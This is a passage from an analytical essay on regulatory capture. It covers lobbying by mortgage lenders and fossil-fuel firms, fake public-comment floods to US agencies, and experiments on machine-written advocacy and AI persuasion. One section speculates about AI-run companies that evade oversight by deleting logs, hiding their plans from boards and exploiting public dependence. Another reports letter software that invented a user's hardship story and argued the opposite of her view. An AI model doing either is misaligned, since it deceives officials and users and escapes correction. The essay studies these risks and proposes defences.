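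Lenders that lobbied on these issues made larger loans relative to their customers' incomes. The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's income, and the ratio was 0.15 higher for lobbying lenders than for comparable lenders, or about 8% of that average. Their lending also became riskier as they lobbied more. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying went with an 11% rise in the share of loans a lender sold on and lending growth that was 3 percentage points higher.

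By 2008, more borrowers had fallen behind on their payments in areas where the lobbying lenders had expanded fastest. Where these lenders' relative growth was one standard deviation higher, the delinquency rate was almost 1.5 percentage points higher. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers, shares in lobbying lenders lost 37% more than those of other financial firms, after adjusting for market movements. They gained 27% when the government announced its bailout. Sixteen of the twenty lenders that had spent the most on lobbying received bailout money.

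Lenders that lobbied were larger and more likely to specialise in subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers), so Igan and colleagues controlled for both differences. They also found that lenders that had lobbied on unrelated financial matters, such as money laundering, did not make riskier loans. When states passed their own laws against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied more in Washington tightened their standards more than others did, so they had probably been taking more of the risks that the laws prohibited.

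All of this connects lobbying with risky lending, but capture requires a connection between lobbying and the rules, for which Igan and colleagues offer much less evidence. They report that 93% of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, and that two important laws to encourage lending did. Most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject, so it would be more informative to know how often similar bills failed when nobody lobbied against them.

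They also can't establish why the lenders lobbied. Some may have specialised in customers whom tighter rules would have excluded, and others may have honestly underestimated the risk of a crash. Both groups would have been lobbying to pass on what they knew or believed. Other lenders may have wanted quick profits even if losses followed, or special treatment from supervisors and a better chance of a rescue.

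Igan and colleagues doubt that optimism fully explains the gap in risk between lobbying lenders and others. The gap was even wider in 2005–07, when the housing market was already showing signs of stress. Optimistic lenders would also have kept more of their loans, but lobbying lenders sold theirs on at an increasing rate. Still, the researchers admit that they can't firmly separate honest lobbying from self-serving lobbying.

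Igan and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of lax rules, which every lender could enjoy, from favours to particular companies. Among the lenders that had made the riskiest loans in 1999, those that lobbied exceeded those that didn't by 0.14 on the loan-to-income measure in 2000–07. Since both groups faced the same rules, they attribute this gap to favours. Among lenders that didn't lobby, the risky ones exceeded the safer ones by 0.16, which they attribute to lax rules. They conclude that the two mattered about equally. This is a rough test, because risky lenders might have kept making riskier loans under any rules.

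The paper warns repeatedly that its results do not prove that lobbying caused the risky lending, yet concludes that the industry's political influence "contributed to the financial crisis". The evidence supports the warning better than the conclusion. Risky lenders may have had more reason to lobby, in which case their lobbying would be a good indicator of danger even if it changed no rules.

### Fossil fuels: what Exxon knew, and what lobbying money bought

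In 2015 journalists found internal memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned about global warming since the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been. Among 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, they found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. They counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the warming that followed was within the statistical uncertainty.

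Between 63% and 83% of the projections passed the comparison with the temperature record. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matches independent scientists' forecasts from the same period. They also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In public, the company overstated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models. Two of the paper's authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

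As with tobacco, this is strong evidence of what the company knew but weak evidence that the company changed public policy. Exxon's scientists knew about as much as academic and government scientists did, and they published some of their projections in journals. Legislators could have got the same forecasts from a university, which complicates the idea that industries win because they control technical knowledge. Exxon's public statements gave people who didn't want to act a reason to doubt those forecasts.

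Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, measured spending on climate lobbying in the US. He searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming", "carbon" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 reports. He estimated that the spending behind them came to more than $2 billion between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million of this, fossil fuel companies $370 million and the transport sector $252 million. Those sectors and the big business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

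Spending on climate lobbying rose and fell with the chance that a law would pass. It was $58 million in the Congress of 2001–02 and $716 million in that of 2009–10, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency and had promised a climate law. It fell to $229 million in 2013–14, although members introduced almost as many climate bills (234, compared with 248). By then government was divided and most of the bills were symbolic.

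What the money achieved is less clear. In the simple contest model, a 10 to 1 advantage gives a 91% chance of victory. But in June 2009, in the year lobbying peaked, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass the Waxman-Markey bill to limit carbon emissions, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. The bill never became law, and policymakers interviewed by another researcher considered lobbying a major reason. One vote doesn't refute a model that allows for occasional upsets. The larger problem is that the 10 to 1 ratio doesn't compare two opposing sides.

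Brulle's method counts everyone who lobbied on climate, whichever side they took. Utilities that generated much of their power from natural gas expected to gain from the bill and lobbied for it, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to both a coalition that supported climate legislation and one that opposed it, possibly because they preferred no law but wanted to influence the details if one passed. Brulle thinks these divisions within industries probably shaped the bill more than environmental groups did.

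He also cites a study of 98 policy issues between 1999 and 2002, in which the resources spent on lobbying had few consistent effects on who won. A very strong bias in favour of leaving things as they were mattered more. This bias helped the fossil fuel companies that opposed the bill, because they only had to stop it at one stage in Congress, while its supporters had to win at every stage.

### Profit, knowledge and dependence in a company run by AI

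An AI-run company in a new industry would start with the same advantage, because few laws would restrain it yet. It could succeed without persuading anyone to act. Critch's stories resemble this more than they resemble bought votes or rewritten rules. Carpenter and Moss's test also has the most trouble detecting this kind of influence, because there is no change in policy to identify.

Profit would easily be concentrated among companies run by AI too. But a production web would contain construction firms, utilities and freight companies, which might disagree as sharply as the gas and coal utilities did. If water ran short, for example, each would want the others to use less. They would be more likely to unite against a rule that affected them all in the same way, such as a requirement for human managers.

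Companies run by AI could be harder for outsiders to check on technical questions than Exxon was. Climate scientists could study the atmosphere without Exxon's files. Outsiders can measure a factory's pollution, but that won't tell them what the company's software is planning. In Critch and Russell's version of the production web, even the board members of fully automated companies can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. So there may be no equivalent of the Exxon memos, which showed that somebody at the company clearly understood the danger.

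Public dependence helped all three industries. Tobacco companies talked about farmers' livelihoods and the economy. Large banks were more likely to receive a bailout, consistent with the idea that a government can't let the biggest ones fail. Fossil fuels are the closest parallel to the production web, since whole economies run on them. Critch and Russell compare people who come to rely on AI with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. A company that people depend on this much can get favourable treatment without much lobbying, because officials already know what would happen if it stopped operating.

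### Would anyone come forward?

People inside or close to tobacco and oil companies helped expose them. Williams copied documents, Wigand spoke out, and Exxon's scientists wrote memos that journalists later found. A company without human staff would have no one whose conscience or grudge might lead them to expose it. It would have logs, but someone outside the company would first have to suspect that they were worth reading.

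The loss may be smaller than it seems, because this safeguard was slow. Forty years passed between the founding of the tobacco industry's research committee and the leak of Williams's documents, and 38 between Exxon's first known warnings in 1977 and the discovery of the memos, even though thousands of people worked for these companies in the meantime. If AI-run companies could do serious harm within a few years, as some of Critch's stories suppose, whistleblowers who took that long would be too late anyway.

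An AI-run company might still have human witnesses. Williams worked for an outside law firm, not for the tobacco company itself. If an AI-run company hired human lawyers and lobbyists because officials trust them, those people would learn things they could disclose. The company would have to choose between the access they provide and the secrecy of doing without them.

Logs could even be better evidence than memos. People write down only part of what they decide, often after a lawyer has told them to be careful, whereas software can record every message and calculation. But the company could delete its logs with a single command, and no paralegal would have taken copies home. Or the company might hand over so much material that investigators couldn't find what mattered, much as Wagner describes companies doing to agencies.

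Legal liability would partly carry over to companies run by AI. The defendants in the tobacco case before Judge Kessler were companies and industry bodies, and oil companies are defendants in the dozens of climate lawsuits that Supran and colleagues mention. A court could fine an AI-run company in the same way, and software that maximises profit might respond to the threat more reliably than a human board would. The threat of prison can deter an executive from a crime that would be profitable for the company, but it gives software no similar reason to refuse. That deterrent would disappear unless the law held owners or directors personally responsible.

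The most promising substitute for a whistleblower is a duty to keep and publish records, which doesn't depend on anyone's courage. Critch and Russell mention that US food and drug regulation already requires grocery stores and pharmacies to keep legible records. Igan and colleagues and Brulle needed no leaks for their work because the 1995 lobbying law had made lobbying spending reports public. That law would need revision to cover lobbying by software. As Brulle explains, it applies to paid lobbyists who devote more than 20% of their time to lobbying, and a program could draft a thousand letters to Congress in a minute and still fall below that threshold.

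## Do floods of fake or machine-written comments change decisions?

Software that can write a thousand letters to Congress in a minute can also flood an agency with comments on a proposed rule. Companies have already tried this without language models. In 2017, contractors working for the US broadband industry filed millions of fake comments.

### The net neutrality comments

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet services in the US, received about 22 million comments when it proposed repealing its net neutrality rules. Those rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites, and from charging companies more for faster delivery. By comparison, *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts 19.77 million published comments across more than 62,000 sets of rulemaking documents on regulations.gov, the website that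 most federal agencies use. That total excludes comments to the FCC, which has its own system.

Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, concluded in an investigation published in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each.

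The coalition hired six lead generators, firms that collect the contact details of possible customers. They were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards in return for a comment, but most faked people's consent. About 1.4 million of the names came from a data breach, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. Two US senators found their names on comments they disagreed with and complained to the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, in a letter that appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021).

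The other side had even more fake comments. A 19-year-old student used automated software to file 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names, and an unknown source filed another 1.6 million. (Fierce Network attributes 9.3 million to the student, which is the sum of the two.)

Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021 (Arbel, 2021, in *New York Attorney General*), and three more firms and their principals agreed to pay $615,000 two years later (Insurance Journal, 2023). The total is slightly more than the coalition spent on the fake comments. James did not penalise the broadband companies, because she found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud". But she wrote that their conduct raised serious concerns, Law&Crime reports. The coalition's whole campaign for repeal cost about $8.2 million, and three of the largest broadband companies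 paid for most of it.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines. The fake comments probably didn't change the result, because Pai had proposed the repeal himself and had voted against the rules when the FCC adopted them in 2015. The fake comments also roughly cancelled out, with 9.3 million for keeping the rules and 8.5 million for repealing them. If the commissioners had counted them all as real, they would have slightly hurt the industry's case.

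The industry wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover", in a phrase from James's investigation. Cover is useful to an official who has already made up his mind. In that sense the campaign resembles the lobbying that Hall and Deardorff describe, in which a lobbyist helps an ally do what he already wants. Such a campaign would be much less useful against a hostile chairman, who could ask where the comments came from.

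The case also suggests that AI won't make floods of comments much cheaper, because they were already very cheap. The industry paid 50 cents per comment in 2017, and the student apparently spent little beyond his own time. But language models can make each comment different and plausible, so that a flood is harder to recognise.

### What agencies do with the comments they receive

A flood of comments can change a decision only if somebody cares how many there are. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer public comments for the federal government, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act (the law behind notice and comment) doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency has to answer significant arguments, and repetition doesn't make an argument more significant.

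Steven Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns at the EPA and found that the campaigns had little influence on the agency's final rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee had earlier compared comments on a set of less prominent rules with the final versions. They found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups.

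Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* and report that Yackee's work as a whole finds that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content. This seems to conflict with Balla's result, but both could be right if agencies respond when many different organisations ask for the same change and not when one organisation gets thousands of people to send the same letter. Agencies would have a reason to treat the two differently, because each organisation might sue, while extra copies of a letter add no new argument.

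The evidence on business influence is also more mixed than the Yackees' result suggests. Some earlier studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, and later studies that used software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found weak links at best. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups and then reject them, which Love interprets as a way to prepare for a challenge in court.

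Tran and colleagues studied what people send to agencies about AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, then removed mass campaigns, attachments shorter than two pages and comments with little text, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked samples by hand.

Comments from businesses cited fewer sources than those from most other organisations. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer-reviewed, though this figure comes from only 117 citations.

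Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for information capture, which Wagner describes as companies burying regulators in technical evidence. If companies were doing this, we would expect their comments to contain more of that evidence. The finding counts against a simple version of the idea, but it is limited because the study measured what commenters supplied, not whether officials acted on it. A count of citations can also miss data and technical recommendations, both of which former EPA officials told another research team they valued. For example, a company may submit figures from its own operations that nobody else has published, so it has no source to cite.

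Firms can also make their best arguments through trade associations. These associations, which usually represent the same companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies and their associations divide the work. If so, businesses' advocacy looks weaker in the study than it is, because their own comments are counted separately from their associations' comments.

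Even if companies now write poorly documented comments, language models could quickly find the missing sources. A company would have to make sure that the sources were real and that it described them accurately, since its opponents could check. But judging by research on what agencies heed, one excellent comment in the company's own name should influence an agency more than a million submitted under strangers' names.

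### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

Regional boards may be easier targets than federal agencies, which have lawyers and a legal duty to explain their decisions. The case that has caused the most alarm about AI involves a regional board.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in much of Los Angeles and its surroundings. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to discourage gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set targets for manufacturers to sell electric models and imposed fees starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

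The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, when it normally received only a few comments on an agenda item. The board then rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, so two members could have reversed the result by switching their votes.

The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, DC, company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for it. He is a partner at a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company. The gas company publicly opposed the rules, but this doesn't establish that it paid for the emails.

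The district's cybersecurity team became suspicious and contacted some of the senders, roughly 175 according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the email and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three denials out of five replies don't prove that most of the emails were fake, though many later accounts treat them as proof. Mary Nichols, who led California's state air regulator for 17 years, writes in the Los Angeles Times that "the flood of fake comments seemingly worked". Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because somebody who has never heard of an email may be more likely to answer a question about it than somebody who remembers sending it. The district said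 it had too few replies to draw a definite conclusion.

Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that the three had forgotten. They may have, since he was speaking nearly a year after the campaign. He had earlier said that the company approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% of them would have had to agree, which doesn't seem absurd for a campaign against higher prices for household appliances. But he cited confidentiality agreements and refused to explain how the company identified people or generated the emails, so outsiders can't check his account.

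AI's role is even less clear. Clevinger said that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, though clients were using it to write letters in others. Clevinger also said that the platform uses AI for tasks such as describing campaign pages. The district did not conclude that AI had generated the emails. So the best-known example of AI being used to defeat a regulation may be an ordinary email campaign by a company that sells AI.

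It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the vote, but the case that they did is stronger than it was for the FCC. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the flood almost certainly influenced the board. The board's members are elected and appointed officials from the region, not specialists who have to answer each argument in writing. In Peltzman's model, an official cares about how many voters a decision will anger, and 20,000 emails look like information about that. But Klink says that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Janet Nguyen, a member who voted against the rules, said they would penalise people by making appliances more expensive, a view she could easily have held without any emails.

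### How much should a flood of letters convince anyone?

An official can learn something from letters because they take effort to write. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, calls this effort "friction" and worries that AI can reduce it to zero. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why that matters.

Suppose a board member thinks there is a 30% chance that most residents oppose a rule. If they do oppose it, she expects a flood of emails 80% of the time. If they don't, she expects one only 5% of the time, because it is hard to organise thousands of people who aren't angry. When a flood arrives, she should update the odds as follows:

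odds after the flood = odds before × P(flood | most oppose) / P(flood | most don't oppose)

This gives odds of (0.3/0.7) × (0.8/0.05), or about 6.9 to 1, so she should be 87% confident that residents oppose the rule. But suppose a consultant with a good mailing list can produce the same flood 60% of the time even when most residents don't mind the rule. The odds become (0.3/0.7) × (0.8/0.6), or about 0.57 to 1, and her confidence should rise only from 30% to 36%.

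So a manufactured flood works best on officials who still think floods are difficult to manufacture. If the South Coast board was one of the last to believe this, the tactic will become less effective as the story spreads. That would also hurt people who really are angry, because their 20,000 letters would move the board member only to 36% too, and they may have no lobbyist to call her instead. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the South Coast rules, expects AI comments to make all comments less credible. He also expects the checks that agencies add in response to discourage people from taking part.

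A company with good access to officials might gain even from a flood of comments that everybody recognises as fake, if the flood makes officials stop paying attention to what the public writes. There is no good evidence yet that anyone has flooded an agency for this purpose.

### Whose comments are they?

People use "fake comments" for practices that differ in who is deceived and who is harmed:

- Some senders don't exist. The student who supported net neutrality made up names.
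- Some senders exist but never agreed. A malattributed comment is one filed under the name of somebody who did not write or approve it, as happened to the two senators.
- Some senders exist and agree, but a campaign or its software wrote the words.

Signing a letter someone else wrote is usually legal, and campaign groups of all kinds have for decades asked supporters to sign form letters. A person who signs a letter she didn't write may still mean it. But an official who receives 5,000 differently worded letters may wrongly conclude that 5,000 people each thought about the subject.

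The misuse of people's names seems to be central to a case in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Common Sense Coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron. It used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, to send the regional air regulator dozens of emails against clean air rules. Nichols recounts that ten residents told the San Francisco Chronicle they hadn't sent the emails in their names. Ten denials among dozens of emails are much stronger evidence than three among 20,000, but they show that somebody misused names, not that AI wrote the text. Some people in North Carolina also denied sending CiviClick emails in support of a gas pipeline expansion.

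### Twelve thousand comments from five templates

The clearest recent federal case did not require AI. On 30 March 2026 the Department of Labor proposed a rule to make it easier for employers to include private equity, cryptocurrency and similar assets in 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer. The plans hold roughly $10 trillion, so the firms that manage such assets had a lot to gain.

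Bloomberg examined the comments and reported in August 2026 that nearly 12,000 of those in favour showed signs of fabrication. The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch* summarises the findings. Each suspicious comment matched one of five templates, down to the punctuation and line breaks, and none included an email address, city or signature. They arrived between 29 April and 5 May. The Daily Beast reported that the daily totals were almost equal until the comments abruptly stopped.

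Some of the named supporters were dead. One comment arrived in May 2026 in the name of Danna Oderman, who had died the previous December. Her son told Bloomberg that she would never have used such language. Karl Giberson, a retired professor, said the comment under his name did not reflect his views. Nobody has publicly identified who sent the comments.

Almost all of the roughly 30,000 opposing comments included contact details and varied in wording, and they arrived throughout the nine-week comment period. The suspicious comments made up most of the support, but even with them, supporters were far outnumbered.

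The result is quite different when only the longer, substantial comments are counted. Gibson Dunn's *DOL 401k Rule Comment Analysis* (2026) finds 121 of these for the rule and 101 against. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that may have clients with an interest in the rule, calls this a pronounced majority, though it is only 55%. The supporters included asset managers, retirement plan recordkeepers, and their trade associations. The industry did well here without fake commenters, in the part of the record that the department is legally required to consider.

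The department told Bloomberg that it focuses on the substance of a comment, not on who sent it or how many people made the same point. That is a fair description of the law, but it gives the department little reason to find out who used the names of dead people. Three Democratic lawmakers asked the Justice Department and the FBI to investigate, and two of them asked the department's inspector general for an audit, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*. Hoff (2026) reported the request on 18 September in *Dems Seek Probe Of Suspect Comments On DOL Proposal*.

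The rule moved ahead anyway, and HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) reports that the final version reached the White House for review on 5 November. The department hasn't released the text, so outsiders can't compare it with the proposal and the comments. But President Trump had ordered the policy before the comment period began. As with net neutrality, the fake support went to officials who already agreed, and the apparent public opposition didn't stop them.

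The templates revealed that this campaign was fake. If a language model had written each comment differently, reporters would have had to rely on the missing contact details, the timing and calls to the supposed senders. Those calls revealed that some of the senders were dead, and they would work just as well however well the comments were written.

### A letter with somebody else's memory

The best direct evidence of AI writing such letters comes from a dispute over the media company Paramount. Paramount wants to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 11 other state attorneys general are suing to stop it. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians to warn that Paramount might leave the state and take thousands of jobs with it. The group's website offered to help them write to Bonta.

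Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposes the merger, tested the site and described the result in The Contrarian. The site asked her to describe a time when she or somebody close to her had lost a job or struggled for money. She typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The software produced a letter in her name that urged Bonta to drop his opposition and recalled a time when "finding consistent work felt impossible", a memory she had not described.

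Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and founded the company behind the software, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. He says the campaign is independent of Paramount but wouldn't say who pays for it. Users can read the letter before sending it, and Antell didn't send hers.

This is one test by an opponent of the merger, so it doesn't show how many people sent letters with invented memories. It does show that the software could ignore what a user wrote and argue for the campaign's position. Someone who agreed with the campaign might not notice, or might not mind, that the story in the letter never happened. If an official called to check, that person would confirm sending the letter.

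Such letters could be more persuasive than form letters because each contains a personal story, though experiments are better evidence of that than one campaign. The letters went to an elected official during a lawsuit and weren't part of notice and comment. Their most likely use was to make a settlement more attractive to him, since a judge would decide the case on the evidence regardless of how many Californians wrote in.

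### Defences

Agencies can start by not publishing misleading totals. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal. The total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day, without a separate identity or letter for each person claimed.

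Comment totals matter even if agencies ignore them, because journalists report them. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to the rules for federal grants, when the website had published about 165,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September and rewrote the description of the count on 10 September. It didn't correct the old totals, so a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation. Gaps between comments received and posted can also have innocent causes. For example, the EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

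The next step is to make it easier to correct the record. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies let people report comments falsely filed in their names and ask for their removal or anonymisation. This is inexpensive and fair, but it depends on people finding out that their names were used. Most people never search a federal website for their own names, and those who have died can't. In October 2026 ACUS asked for public views on how agencies process comments, so it may update its advice.

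An agency can also contact a random sample of the senders itself. The South Coast district tried this but stopped too early. With 100 replies, it could have estimated the share of false senders to within about 10 percentage points, if the people who replied were similar to those who didn't. Calling or writing to the 170 people who ignored its first message would have cost little for a rule that the district expected to prevent thousands of deaths.

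Checking everyone's identity before they comment is more thorough but has greater drawbacks. The South Coast district is considering a system to verify that a human sends each submission. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code or a person's connection to the issue, and letting people remain anonymous in public once the agency has validated them. They worry that heavier checks would put people off, partly because an agency might leak their data. People who want to complain about an employer or a landlord have good reason to fear a leak.

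Identity checks would stop most invented senders and make stolen names harder to use, but they wouldn't stop real people from willingly submitting machine-written comments. A company with money can always find some people willing to do this, particularly if those people depend on the company for work or cheap goods, so a production web of the kind Critch describes would have the least need to forge names.

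Cabaldon's bill in California, SB 1159, is instead based on who wrote the comment. It would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI, and would make clear that a "member of the public" in the state's laws on open meetings and public records does not include AI systems. This would be easy to apply to a program that comments in its own name, but much harder to apply to an AI-drafted letter that a resident read, changed slightly and sent. An agency that ignored such a letter might be ignoring someone who used AI because she isn't confident in English.

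The net neutrality case suggests that a law could instead target whoever pays for a comment campaign. The broadband companies paid for a service that contractors carried out fraudulently, and the companies escaped penalties because James couldn't show that they knew about the fraud. A law could require funders to prove that the senders agreed, and require the campaign to name its funder. In Southern California, such a law would have required answers to the questions that Klink and Clevinger didn't answer.

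It would be particularly useful for companies run by AI. "Direct knowledge" is already hard to prove when a coalition hires a firm that hires other firms. It would be harder to prove if one company's software bought the campaign from another's and nobody at either company had read any of the letters.

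## Can machine-written advocacy persuade officials and voters?

Real comment campaigns rarely show whether the writing persuaded anyone, because officials have often already made up their minds and nobody can rerun the decision without the letters. In an experiment, researchers can change who wrote the text and keep everything else the same. They have done this with thousands of members of the public and with the offices of thousands of US state legislators. None of the experiments on machine-written advocacy measured whether a vote or a rule changed.

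### Passing as a person

In October 2019 the US government was taking comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Max Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on earlier public comments and wrote a program to submit the results. As he reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), the program filed 1,001 comments in four days, 55% of the 1,810 comments on the plan. The website eventually blocked one of his internet addresses but missed the others, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). Weiss then withdrew the comments.

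He also recruited 108 people online, trained them on easier examples, and asked them to sort 26 comments into human-written and machine-written. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as chance.

This measures whether readers can recognise a machine's writing, not whether the writing convinced them, and the readers weren't officials. An agency can also see things that these readers couldn't, such as the timing that helped expose the fake comments on retirement plans.

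Passing as human may not help machine-written advocacy much, because the decision on Idaho's Medicaid plan was supposed to depend on evidence. Federal officials must reject such a plan if it wouldn't advance Medicaid's objectives, and courts had already blocked similar plans in three states.

### Choosing bills and drafting letters

John Nay's experiment in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* covers an earlier stage of lobbying, in which a company works out which bills matter to it. Nay used an OpenAI model from late 2022 to assess whether a bill in Congress might affect a company, based on the bill's title, summary and subjects and the company's description of its own business. He already had the answers for 485 pairs of bills and companies.

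The model correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company 75.1% of the time. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 70.9%. The model got about 20 more of the 485 answers right than that program would have. But the previous model scored only 52.2%, so the technology was improving quickly.

Nay then had the model write to the sponsors of the relevant bills. One of its first letters, written for the drug company Alkermes, warmly supported a bill that would make Medicare (the public health insurance programme for older Americans) negotiate drug prices, even though the company stood to lose from it. Nay added instructions that the company wanted profits and little regulation, and that the letter should give broader reasons for changes meant to help the company. The next letter asked the government to consider research and manufacturing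 costs when negotiating.

This experiment tested competence. Nay judged the letters himself and didn't try them on any legislators. A person also had to notice that the first letter argued for the wrong side. A current model would probably understand a drug company's interests without the hint, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with one.

### Getting a reply

Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent machine-written letters to real politicians, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 their student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, learned from these letters and wrote more. The researchers then emailed 32,398 messages to about 7,200 state legislators, four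 or five to each.

Legislators' offices answered the machine-written emails almost as often as the students' emails, with an overall gap of about 2 percentage points. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. On education, the machine-written emails got slightly more replies, though the difference could easily be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their response rates were about 4 points lower.

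Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible, since a busy office wouldn't answer obvious nonsense. That seems reasonable, but a reply doesn't mean the office agreed with the email. The students were also writing as invented constituents, so the experiment can't show how student-written or machine-written emails would do against emails from real ones.

Replies can also be routine. *How congressional offices process constituent communication* reports that US congressional staff estimate that at least 66% of incoming messages are form emails, and that offices increasingly turn their mail into data. An email that gets a reply has probably also been counted, which is of some use to a campaign, but the legislator may never have seen the email.

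Some of GPT-3's letters were recognizable as machine-written. One came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, and others lacked any detail about the district. Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, and a campaign with a good voter database could supply the local details.

We can learn even less from a reply now that legislators' offices use the same technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that members of Congress and their staff use AI to sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 people to play legislators' staff and answer constituents' emails using suggestions from a language model. If software sorts the letters and drafts the answers, a high reply rate may only show that the office's software handles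 machine-written letters well.

Campaigners have had good reason to want letters that look individual. According to ModernAction's *Answer what matters*, 92% of staff think individual messages influence undecided lawmakers, compared with 56% for form letters. ModernAction provides a tool for contacting legislators, so it has an interest in the higher number. Staff may also value individual letters mainly for the effort behind them, which AI removes. McCabe, an elected representative, writes in *Arguing with the machine* that he already refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as real contact with constituents, though he can only refuse the ones he recognises.

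### Changing opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people who are good at persuasion, a much harder test. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a machine about something unrelated to politics.

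The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to persuade by providing information. They beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
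| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

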